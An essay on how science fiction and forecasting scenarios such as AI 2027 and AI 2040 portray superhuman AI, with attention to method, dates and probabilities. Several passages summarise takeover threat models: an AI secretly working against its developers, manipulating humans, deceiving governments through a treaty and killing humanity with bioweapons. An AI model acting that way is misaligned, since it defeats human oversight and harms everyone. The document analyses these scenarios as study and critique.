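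Critics disagree about whether the larger mystery has a solution. Raulerson thinks the singularity is the only explanation left at the end. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* suggests that Vinge favoured that theory but never confirmed it, and Publishers Weekly's *Marooned in Realtime* (1988) called the cause "hotly contested". The SF Encyclopedia's own entries differ, since *Vinge, Vernor* treats humanity's departure as a fact, while the one on the singularity says only that Vinge implies it. Vinge weighted the evidence towards the singularity, and in an afterword he said he expected a real one. A writer who wanted more doubt could give the alien theory a better clue.

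A story that skips the singularity loses its most intelligent minds. The novelist and critic Jo Walton said in *Murder in deep time* (2009) that she kept rereading the book for the diary written on the empty Earth by Marta, a woman the singularity left behind. Walton considered the diary the best part of the novel.

### Changing the physics

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge includes superhuman minds but restricts where they can exist. He divides the galaxy into Zones with different physical laws, as *A Finite Future* (Walton, 2011) describes. Superhuman AI works in the outermost Zone, the Transcend. In the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light, but machines reach only human intelligence. In the Slow Zone, neither faster-than-light travel nor human-level AI is possible, and people live much as they do in hard science fiction. Because the singularity is confined to one region, characters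 can approach it, trade with it and run away from it.

Human characters can also talk to a superhuman being. In io9's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge recalled a scene in which humans ask one for help against the Blight, a hostile intelligence. It answers like a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants, saying it could help but isn't willing to get into a shooting match. The reply is believable because avoiding a damaging fight helps with almost any goal, so Vinge could give the being a motive without knowing what else it cared about.

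Vinge admitted that the Zones rest on a magical assumption and that the book "isn't about the real Singularity". Readers can learn from it how weaker minds might deal with stronger ones, but not how to live where the stronger ones can go anywhere.

### Going through it with a family

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), which began as nine magazine stories, follows the Macx family through the singularity, over the 21st century and beyond. Vinge (2005) said in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* that such books attempt the "nearly impossible" task of telling a fun story about characters who are slipping beyond human understanding.

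Stross changes the world faster than he changes most of his characters. Machines take the solar system apart to build computers, and the family keeps moving outward. In the last chapter, *Survivor*, humans live in places such as a spinning diamond cylinder 50 kilometres long, about ten light-years from the wreckage of Earth. The solar system is off limits to them.

In Stross's story, the machines have replaced the human economy with Economics 2.0. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) quotes his description. He starts from money and options trading, which the reader knows about, and says that "some kind of insanely baroque" framework based on the players' desires and experiences has replaced them. He adds that the family's robot cat distrusts the new system. The reader learns what the system replaced and how an observer feels about it,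 and Stross doesn't have to work out how it would function.

The cat, Aineko, is the book's real superhuman character. The LessWrong post *Accelerando as a slow, reasonably nice takeoff story* praised the novel, and Stross replied in a comment that it missed a key point. Aineko narrates the book. It is a superintelligent AI that has found humans easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet, and the human "survivors" in the last chapter are simulations that it runs for its own reasons. Stross uses the same disguise as Vinge, and the risk is that readers won't see through it. Even a reader who cared enough about the book to write about it missed the disguise and thought the ending was happier than Stross intended.

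### Living under superhuman rulers

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987 to 2012, the transition happened long before the stories begin. AIs called Minds run the starships and enormous artificial habitats, and trillions of people live among them without money or compulsory work. The Minds appear as characters who joke, gossip and give their ships silly names, but Banks doesn't show most of their thinking.

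Banks usually follows a character who understands only part of what the Minds are doing. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends Gurgeh, a master of board games, to an empire where a vastly complicated game decides who rules. Gurgeh concentrates on winning, and learns near the end that the Culture was using him to bring the empire down. The last page reveals that the narrator is a drone that had manipulated him from the beginning. Banks had to invent one good plan and hide it until the end. The plot uses Vingean uncertainty, since a reader who trusts the Minds can expect them to succeed without seeing how.

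It is difficult to make human choices matter in these stories. In Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks the Mind that runs his habitat whether it could write a symphony as good as his. The Mind says it could, so he asks why he should bother composing. It replies by describing people who climb a mountain for days and find others at the top who flew there. That is a decent answer for the composer, but a novelist still needs something to go wrong, and Banks often sets the trouble outside the Culture or on its borders. His Minds also sound like very witty humans, because a human wrote their dialogue. He keeps stranger beings offstage by having whole civilisations "Sublime", which means leaving the ordinary universe for an existence that the people left behind can't properly describe.

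### Did the idea frighten writers?

Walton thought that novelists could have ignored the singularity. In an essay for Reactor (2008), she called it a great idea for a story, "maybe even two or three stories", but said that so many people had come to believe in it that authors felt they had to write about beings past comprehension or explain why there hadn't been a singularity. That left less room for the kind of book she liked best, with aliens, spaceships and somewhat better technology. She compared the singularity to Ursula Le Guin's Gethenians, who have a sex for only part of each month, but whom nobody treats as a reason for writers to stop inventing species with two sexes.

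Walton also predicted that the singularity would never happen, because technologies improve for a while and then level off, as the speed of passenger jets did. That comparison looks much weaker for AI now than it did in 2008. Her complaint about fiction still holds, though, because novelists don't have to think a future is likely to write about it. A writer who expects superhuman AI within ten years can still write about human traders on Mars in 2300.

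It is hard to say how many writers the idea put off. Walton's evidence was her own reading and a request for recommendations that turned up only one book she wasn't already reading. Vinge estimated in his USENIX talk that about half of modern interstellar adventures had posthuman or transhuman players in the background, which would leave about half without them.

Walton herself supplies part of the best reply to her argument. At a convention panel described in io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?*, she compared Vinge's constraint to the sonnet form. She granted that he had written excellent fiction under it, but said that "a sonnet is not the only poem you would want to write". In *A Finite Future* she showed what the constraint had produced in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). The novel is set in the Slow Zone, among people whose technology stopped advancing long ago.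 Programmer-archaeologists dig through old layers of code, and people call abandoned hopes such as AI the "Failed Dreams". Vinge might never have thought of that society if he had felt free to ignore the singularity.

In *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, the first chapter of his book, Raulerson suggests that the singularity may have ended earnest science fiction that makes concrete, checkable claims about real future events, except for claims on a very small scale. Stross, who had complained that Vinge's idea had spoiled the punchbowl for everyone, said that writers could ignore it or use it "as fertiliser". Raulerson sees Stross and his contemporaries doing the latter, usually satirically.

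The exception is bigger than it sounds. *Rainbows End*, which came out before Raulerson's book, contains many checkable claims about what people in California would wear, study and ride in by 2025. Raulerson is more convincing about galactic empires, which Vinge had found hard to write about honestly. Outside fiction, people still publish serious accounts of the future with specific dates.

### Why disasters are easier to write

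The journalist Annalee Newitz objected instead that visions of the singularity assume technology will solve problems but overlook the new ones it will create. Cory Doctorow, a novelist who has written with Stross, answered in Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010). He wrote that this might be true of people who believe in the singularity, but that novels about it are full of "problems lurking inside the solutions".

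Novelists look for problems because a plot needs trouble. Bad outcomes are also simpler to describe. If everyone dies, the author knows that no one will be alive the next day or a million years later. The AI may go on to do incomprehensible things, but the human part of the story is over. A flourishing world is harder to describe because it keeps changing. If its people live for centuries and can redesign their own minds, the author has to say what they do next, and then what their new selves prefer.

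An author might plan such a life in detail, but anyone living it could ask a superintelligence for something better and would probably get it within minutes. Campbell's objection therefore applies to good worlds as well as to good minds, because a world that a superintelligence has arranged well should be better than anything the author can design. Ruined worlds avoid this problem because readers don't expect them to be arranged well.

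Writers can portray some bad outcomes without describing much of the future. In Vinge's novella "The Cookie Monster", a woman starting a new job in customer support discovers that she is a software copy, and that her employer keeps resetting her to the same first day. Because her days repeat, the events of one day are enough to describe years of her existence. In his USENIX talk, Vinge lists the story under "nightmare analogies" and remarks that plenty of unpleasant jobs will probably remain for minds of about human intelligence.

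How easy a future is to describe is a poor guide to how likely it is. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving the transition, spread evenly over 1,000 very different ways of life, and a 40% chance of dying out. Each way of life then has a probability of 0.06%. Novelists who wanted the single most likely setting would all choose extinction, even though survival is more likely in this example. The example doesn't show that survival is more likely in reality. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very unlikely, but their reasons concern the goals of AI systems, and the difficulty of writing a happy ending isn't further evidence for their view.

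People tend to judge an event more likely after a vivid account of it, so this probably skews readers' expectations, though not simply towards doom. Extinction leaves nobody to tell the story, so authors prefer disasters with survivors, such as the 300 in *Marooned in Realtime*. They also like enemies whom a few brave people can beat, which makes superhuman AI look weaker than it would be. Many leave it out of the story altogether. Vinge told *Reason* that the singularity might be the most likely non-catastrophic future, but he needed human heroes, so it is far offstage in *The Peace War* and never happens in *A Deepness in the Sky*. His plots therefore don't reflect his forecast.

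Authors can make a good outcome easier to write by showing less of it. Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" (1989) follows one woman with no interest in technology before, during and after the singularity. Stiegler only has to design the next change she might accept, rather than her whole civilisation. When her mind has grown far beyond a human one, he describes it as many activities held together by the undertone of a song. In the MetaFilter discussion *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme* (2010), one reader's response to the story was "retch", and another called it one of the best they had ever read.

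## Writing a dated scenario step by step

A dated scenario starts from the present, and its author has to say what happens next, often month by month, until superhuman minds are in charge. A novelist can skip this transition or keep the superhuman minds offstage. Readers of a scenario also ask whether the author thinks these things will happen, which they rarely ask about a novel.

Two scenarios by the same group show why a writer needs to say whether a scenario is a prediction or a recommendation. In both, the United States and China make a deal about AI in 2029. In the main ending of *AI 2027*, from April 2025, the two countries' AIs propose the deal and use it to cheat the humans. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, the deal prevents a race to superintelligence. If 2029 passes without a deal, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about something, but *Plan A* won't have been, because it describes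 what governments should do.

| Kind of claim | What the author is telling the reader | What counts against it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | I expect events to go roughly like this. | Events go differently. | *AI 2027* |
| Illustration | Events could go like this, and most other paths end the same way. | Many other paths end differently. | The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
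| Recommendation | People should do this, and these results would follow. | The results wouldn't follow, or another plan would do better. | *AI 2040: Plan A* |

An author who doesn't say whether a story is a forecast, an illustration or a recommendation leaves readers to guess. Readers who mistake an illustration for a forecast will think that one wrong detail refutes it, and those who mistake a recommendation for a forecast will think the author is naive about governments.

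### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post describing the next five years of AI. It held up well, and OpenAI hired him a year later, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to produce the sequel.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) one period at a time. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked themselves "what would happen next", wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending, with no particular one in mind. Then they scrapped the draft and began again, and they did this many times. Starting again lets writers correct earlier chapters in light of later ones. For example, they may find in chapter ten that a government needed to start building something in chapter three.

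*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which each participant plays one party in the story and pursues that party's goals. A writer working alone decides what every party does, and can easily make a government overlook its own interests to suit the plot. A participant playing that government is more likely to defend those interests. More than 100 people also gave feedback on the scenario, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and in technical work on AI.

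In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the story, explained that the team used its forecasts in different ways. Early on, the team estimated how much computing power companies would have and copied those numbers into the story. For the AI's goals, they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. Much later, they finished forecasting when superhuman AI would arrive and how fast it would improve. By then, moving the main events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mostly used these forecasts to explain the story's dates and changed the dates little.

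While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 in the story because it was still his single most likely year and also, Alexander admits, because it would be "annoying to change". This was a weakness in the procedure, since the date in the title had become one of the hardest things to revise. Another author could settle the dates first, or could date the later chapters from an event, such as "eight months after the first superhuman programmer", until the final draft.

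Lifland also pointed out that a scenario becomes unrealistically calm if its author always chooses the most likely event. Suppose that every month there is a 3% chance of something very strange. An author who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include a strange event, even though the chance of at least one over five years is about 84% (1 − 0.97^60). The authors tried to avoid this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events, though each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

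### Why there are two endings

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. By then the leading American AI company, called OpenBrain in the story, depends on an AI called Agent-4 for its research, and its safety team has found signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the ending that the authors wrote first and thought more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control.

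Lifland gave Filan two main reasons for the second ending. The team wanted to work out what success would look like and where the two outcomes diverge. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

The second ending is a conditional forecast. The authors asked what would most likely happen if humans did keep control, starting from the same bad situation. They dislike many of the choices their characters make in it, and they warn readers not to take it as a recommendation. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction, hoping that it will fulfil itself. They deny doing this and hope that their story won't come true.

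In the hopeful ending the team published, humanity is lucky that a few months are enough to make the AI safe. They spent some time trying to write a version with a longer slowdown, which would have ended well even if the problem had turned out to be harder, but they couldn't find political assumptions that allowed it and also seemed realistic. This suggests that the political assumptions are the part of a hopeful forecast that needs the most support, though it doesn't prove that a longer slowdown is impossible. The same group returned to the problem a year later.

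### An "impossible task"

AI 2027 describes its own project as an "impossible task". It compares predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, except that superhuman AI departs even further from past cases.

They give several reasons for trying anyway. The American military runs war games about Taiwan without expecting to foresee every battle. Writing out the whole story made the authors notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. A concrete prediction also lets people judge years later who was right, and Lifland told Filan that it gives critics a place to start, because they can point to the event they think wouldn't happen.

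These reasons are good, but only the one about judging the story later requires it to be a forecast. For that purpose, the authors have to say how much confidence each part deserves. The military comparison and the discoveries made while writing would justify the exercise even if every date turned out to be wrong.

AI 2027 does this in two boxes beside the story. The first, at the end of 2026, explains that the forecast up to that point mainly extends straight lines for computing power, improvements in algorithms and scores on standard tests. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research so much that the forecast has to bend those lines upwards, and the box describes these effects as "inherently much less predictable". In the story, AIs take the year 2027 to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The second box says this could happen up to five times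 faster or slower, or anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

The second box comes in October 2027, at the fork. The AIs are now more capable than the best humans in most fields, so guessing their strategy is like guessing the chess moves of a much better player. This is called Vingean uncertainty. Because of it, AI 2027 could have said only that Agent-4 finds some way to win, but it goes further because stopping there would have lost much of the project's value.

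### From trend lines to invention

The events that lead to the main ending of AI 2027 are based on measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AIs can complete by how long a skilled human would need for them. In the figures AI 2027 uses, this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. By its calculation, if the trend kept speeding up, AIs would by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human years. In the story, Agent-3, an AI that writes code better than any human, arrives that month.

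The scenario already assumes that the doublings speed up. If task length doubled every four months, it would double six times in two years and grow 64-fold, from one hour to eight working days. To reach tasks that take years in that time, the doublings have to come faster and faster.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027* objected that the model behind the date hardly depended on what AIs can do now. In 40 to 45% of cases, the length of task AIs could complete doubled faster and faster, becoming infinite within 25 to 90 months whatever its starting value. An *AI 2027* author replied that the reader's own graph showed a wide range of medians, from 2027 to 2035, but later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when it started from very short tasks. The measurements support a story in which AI gets much better at programming, but the year depends heavily on an assumption about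 how the trend will change.

Writers also have to judge which trend to extend. Another reader thought that Chinese companies had gone from five years behind the Americans to perhaps three months behind in only two years. Extending that trend would put China ahead by 2026, and the reader gave this at least an even chance. The scenario kept China behind because China has far fewer chips. Both forecasts extended trends, so choosing between them required an argument about causes.

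The next part of AI 2027 relies on estimates of how much AIs would speed up AI research, which nobody had seen happen on this scale. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed. AI 2027 guesses that this makes algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and each extra programmer helps less than the one before. It dates the later milestones by estimating how long humans would need to get from one to the next, then adjusting for how much the AIs speed up the work. A step that would take humans five years takes six months if AIs make progress ten times as fast. By September 2027 progress is 50 times as fast, and Agent-4 makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week.

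None of this determines Agent-4's goals. "AI 2027" says that experts disagree about what goals such an AI would have, and that it describes one hypothesis because the project requires something concrete. In the story, training teaches the AI to gather information, resources and influence because these help it do its job. At first it reasons each time about how they serve its users. This takes effort and sometimes gets in the way, so further training gradually removes that reasoning and leaves an AI that wants knowledge and influence for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

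The hypothesis is convenient for an author because Agent-4 wants for their own sake the things that, by instrumental convergence, an AI would probably seek as means to whatever goals it had. An AI that wanted something else could behave in much the same way until it had taken over. The events up to the takeover therefore depend less on the 10 or 20% guess than they seem to, provided that the AI's real goals conflict with what humans want. What the AI does afterward depends almost completely on the guess.

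AI 2027 also partly answers Campbell's objection that nobody can write a mind much better than their own. Its authors don't know whether a superintelligence could persuade anybody of anything, so their plot doesn't require it. Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designs to serve its own interests, wins power through ordinary office politics and lobbying. The authors say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the skills of a typical corporate lobbyist. A plan that could succeed with human skill should also succeed with more, so readers don't have to take a stroke of genius on trust. However, the plan shows only the least a superintelligence might manage, and a real one would probably do something better.

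A superhuman character's failure is harder to explain. In the hopeful ending, the committee cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory. A reader asked why Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity and could see the danger coming, let this happen. A co-author called this a good objection, which he had considered before publication. He had kept the story unchanged because Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at politics, and the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. The reader replied that the committee would have to plan and test the operation without alerting the AI that guards its computers. The co-author also suggested treating the point as an objection to the hopeful ending, since Agent-4 does use politics to get its way in the other ending.

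For the years after 2027, the scenario relies on comparisons instead of measurements. By the end of 2028, factories directed by Agent-5 produce a million robots a month. To estimate how fast a robot economy could grow, AI 2027 notes that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, that plants and insects often multiply within weeks, and that bacteria need only hours. These comparisons show that fast growth is physically possible, but they leave the actual speed uncertain by a factor of thousands. AI 2027 likens the task to the inventors of the steam engine trying to predict a modern car factory.

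The final events are mostly invention. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs persuade both governments to replace them with a single new AI that will supposedly serve everyone but in fact serves only its two predecessors. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. By 2035 data centres and laboratories cover the Earth. Creatures bred from humans, as corgis were from wolves, sit in something like offices and approve of everything the AIs do, because approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Distance still limits the robots, which have spread only through the solar system because the nearest star is four light years away. But the creatures in the offices follow from a guess about goals and a guess about how an AI with those goals would satisfy them, with no support from the METR data.

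### Is it fiction?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of predictions about AI, objected that *AI 2027* is fiction. That is a fair description of its last chapters, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim much more for them. They wrote at the outset that "much of this is guesswork", and they sometimes identify the guesses. In one note, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't at all confident about the type of contract the Pentagon signs with OpenBrain, and that they picked one to make the scenario concrete.

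The charge fits the early chapters less well. The notes predict, for example, that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores 70%. Getting such a number wrong counts against a forecaster but not a novelist. The authors defend concreteness on this basis, since nobody can check a vague story years later. Marcus's word describes how the later part of the book was written better than it describes the book's purpose.

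He still has a point about how such a story persuades people. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the website credits him with "the fun parts". Lifland told Filan that a scenario makes the subject feel more real than an abstract argument does. This helps the scenario reach readers, but the feeling comes from the writing and isn't evidence that the events will happen. The invented chapters can feel as real as the ones built on data. One admirer on LessWrong complained that the hopeful ending made heroes of wise and attractive safety researchers, and thought it might look self-serving to undecided readers.

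An author can reduce this problem by marking, in the story itself, the points where it starts to rely on guesswork. *AI 2027* keeps most of its warnings in boxes and notes, which hurried readers will skip. A chapter could open with a line such as "From here on, we are guessing what the AI wants."

### One story standing for many

Yudkowsky and Soares included an extinction story about an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but its purpose is more modest than a forecast's. It is meant to tie together the abstract arguments of the book's first part and let readers picture one way the danger could unfold. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that every detail in a story about the future is a chance for the story to be wrong, and that they can no more predict the order of future breakthroughs than the weather a month from now.

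Yudkowsky and Soares begin their story as soon as possible, though they are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon. A later start would have forced them to invent everything that happened in between, and those details would have distracted readers. They chose the date for this practical reason, so it isn't one of the story's main claims, as it would be in a forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares also made their story tidier than they expect the future to be. Most people in 1925 had never driven a car, listened to the radio or seen a refrigerator. Someone who tried to tell them about social media and obesity would first have had to change their whole picture of the world. The true story of the next decades would probably sound just as odd to us, so Yudkowsky and Soares call theirs "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Lifland worried that *AI 2027* contained too few strange events.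 That is a reasonable worry for a forecaster, but a writer who is illustrating an argument can leave such events out so that readers can follow it.

The supplement sketches three other ways such a story could start. Researchers might find a better method of learning or memory that suddenly makes AIs far more general. Progress might stall for years until somebody finds a new algorithm. Or AIs might improve steadily through a long series of patches, without a breakthrough, until they are strong enough to push humanity aside. Yudkowsky and Soares think all of these lead to the same end. Sable also has many options, and the story follows one of them arbitrarily.

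This suggests testing an illustration by changing a detail and seeing whether the ending stays the same. Suppose Sable's plan fails because a technician comes back early from lunch. If Sable has another plan that works, the technician's timing was incidental. If the change saves humanity, the original ending depended on that timing, and the story illustrates an AI's luck more than a general danger. *AI 2027* contains an illustration in this sense. Lifland told Filan that once everyone defers to AIs with the wrong goals, the outcome is "overdetermined", and that the biological weapons are just one mechanism the team chose.

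One story can't show that most paths end in ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred would be more convincing, but even a hundred wouldn't measure how common ruin is, because the two of them would choose which stories to write. Stories by people who disagree with them would be a better test. In the supplement, they invite readers to write some, and predict that the hopeful ones will make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. A reader who writes a hopeful story and thinks its AI is realistic has learned that the disagreement is about the book's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their case rests on those arguments rather than on the story.

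### A plan told as a story

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is about the long slowdown that *AI 2027* couldn't make realistic. In it, Larsen, Dean and four co-authors describe what they think governments should do, which they call Plan A. They solved the earlier problem by assuming that the American government makes good choices. Everyone else behaves naturally, and the Chinese government still cheats when it would benefit.

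The authors say they recommend adopting the plan but don't expect it to happen. They present the effects that follow as predictions, so the whole scenario is a conditional claim about what would happen if the plan were adopted.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger AIs in inspected data centres, and both countries raise the permitted level together. |
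| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work. |
| About 2040 | Humans give AIs that they have good reason to trust a veto over dangerous acts such as nuclear attacks, and superintelligence follows. |

Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing but isn't an author this time, explains how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Training a powerful AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. The two governments take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones through sales records and power use, and move them into data centres where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.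 The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the missing 1.5%.

That hidden remainder is one reason the plan doesn't involve waiting a century. Treaties also fall apart, and chips and algorithms keep improving until dangerous AI no longer needs a huge data centre. The plan is therefore to use the time quickly by publishing all AI research, letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and putting vast numbers of expert-level AIs to work on making later AIs safe. Nobody has to trust these AIs completely, because they work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built up under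 it, so neither gains by having waited.

Even with the slowdown, the economy would grow faster than it ever has, roughly doubling every year. People who lose their jobs would live on a citizen's dividend, which Alexander puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

Figures like these let readers check whether the story is consistent. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is between seven and eight doublings, so the economy can't double every year that decade. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles annually grows fourfold. Alexander explains that the dividend follows the supply of computing power, which must therefore grow much faster than everything else. None of this refutes the plan, but readers couldn't make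 these checks on a paper that only promised "broadly shared prosperity".

### Scenario scrutiny

The authors chose a story partly to test their own advice. They call the method **scenario scrutiny**, and the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains it. Someone who proposes a policy has to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which that policy makes the world better. The author keeps asking two questions:

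1. What happens next?
2. Is the world in equilibrium? That is, has everybody already done what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing?

If the story needs somebody to ignore an obvious opportunity, its author has to explain why they would.

The method exposed a flaw in the team's own plan. In a draft, they had the United States and China agree to pause before either built an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When they asked how each side would know that the other had stopped, they realised that much of the necessary inspection technology didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. Alexander says the technology would take a year or two to get ready, so for a deal in 2029, somebody has to start work in 2027 or 2028, before the governments have agreed to anything. A reader of the policy "agree to pause, and verify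 it" could easily have missed that. The team changed their present priorities after noticing it.

The same questions reveal gaps in other proposals. One is to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments have often done for workers replaced by machines. But if AI can do all office work, these workers have to move into manual or personal jobs, and the writer then has to say how long the AIs will take to design robots that do those jobs too. Another proposal is to "beat China to superintelligence". Suppose that America wins by a year, and China starts a crash programme to catch up. Gwern, a writer whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what America would do with the year.

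Passing the test is only a minimum. The paper compares it to asking a building firm for a blueprint, which doesn't guarantee a good building but does rule out firms that have no idea how to build one. The paper also lists the method's drawbacks. Readers get stuck on unimportant details. Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely to its author as well as its readers. And a plan that works in one story may fail in others, so its author should try it in several.

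Asking whether the world is in equilibrium can also mislead. One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on pride or whim, so a story in which every country follows its interests will be wrong about them. The method allows for people who don't act in their own interests, as long as the story gives the reason. But no writer can list in advance all the insults and grudges that might wreck a deal. A careful writer would have a leader walk out of the talks for a bad reason and see whether the plan recovers.

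### Would anyone follow Plan A?

Most objections to Plan A concern politics. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan should have stated its political assumptions. The story needs leaders who, by 2028, believe in a race to superintelligence and see China as central to it, and the reader doubted that politicians think this way. The reader also asked why the American government wouldn't take over the AI companies, since it has the legal powers to do so and the move would be popular. A commenter in the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the plan was too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

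The authors partly agree, putting the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander says Kokotajlo also meant the plan as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, people can ask where it leads and whether that outcome is as good.

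This reply is partly right. A doctor's advice to stop smoking isn't wrong just because the patient probably won't follow it. But the patient has to be able to follow the advice, and following only half of it shouldn't cause harm. An American government that published all its research and then failed to get a deal might be worse off than one that never published or sought a deal. So the political objections matter most where they show that an important step is out of reach, or that the plan is dangerous if only part of it is carried out.

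Other critics say the plan wouldn't work even if governments adopted it. In the LessWrong discussion that the AI Futures Project started, one reader argued that inspecting data centres won't be enough if researchers remain free to publish, because somebody may discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI can run on modest hardware that no inspector would find. The reader wanted laws against spreading new research, almost the opposite of Plan A's transparency.

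One author answered that Plan A does try to slow down progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether the AIs are safe. He was open to stricter rules if governments became willing to adopt them. Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of the efficient algorithm and could run it in secret.

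Plan A depends on a prediction that dangerous AI will keep requiring large numbers of chips until the late 2030s. The critic disputes that prediction, which is a more serious objection to a recommendation than doubting that anyone will listen. If the prediction is wrong, inspectors could do their work perfectly and still miss dangerous AI being developed at sites they aren't watching.

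## Using branches and probabilities

Whether governments will adopt Plan A, the slowdown in *AI 2040*, is a separate question from whether it would work if they did. If a reader thinks the plan has a 10% chance of being adopted and a 70% chance of working once adopted, the chance that both happen is 7%. The 7% alone doesn't show whether the reader's doubts are about the politics or about the plan.

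### Keeping the assumption separate

A writer can reason conditionally by treating an assumption as true, working out what would follow, and only then asking how likely the assumption is. This keeps doubts about the assumption from interfering with the reasoning about its consequences.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) used this method to study nuclear war. In three workshops, subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated how likely specific hypothetical crises were to escalate. They didn't have to estimate how likely the crises themselves were. Participants in other studies estimate the chance that somebody will use a nuclear weapon anywhere in the world over many years, which combines the chance of a crisis with the chance that it escalates.

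A sound conditional claim may reveal very little about how likely its conclusion is. Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that engineers learn to run copies of human brains. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance of this happening before other kinds of AI take over most work. If it does happen, the reader thinks there is an 80% chance that it will push wages below what a human needs to live on. The chance of both is 1.6%. But wages could collapse in the other 98% of cases too, so the overall chance of a collapse could be anything from 1.6% to 99.6%. To narrow that range, the reader has to consider futures the book doesn't cover.

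### Multiplying along a story, adding across stories

A story with several steps is a chain of conditional claims. The **chain rule** of probability gives the chance that all of them come true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each new step adds another factor, and the writer has to estimate each factor on the assumption that everything before it has already happened. Consider a story with eight steps:

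1. A company builds an AI that programs better than any human.
2. The company uses it for most of its own research.
3. That research becomes at least ten times as fast.
4. The resulting AI surpasses humans at nearly everything.
5. It wants something that its developers didn't intend.
6. The company's safety team finds evidence of this.
7. The managers keep using the AI anyway.
8. The AI takes control away from humans.

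Suppose each of a story's eight steps is 80% likely given the ones before it. The chance that the first four all happen is 0.8^4, or about 41%. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so the whole story probably won't happen even though each step is likely.

The ending is more likely than the story, because the AI could also take control if the safety team finds nothing. There is a 33% chance that the first five steps all happen, and in a fifth of those cases the team misses the evidence. If the AI then succeeds 90% of the time, this second route adds about 6 percentage points, raising the chance of the ending to about 23%.

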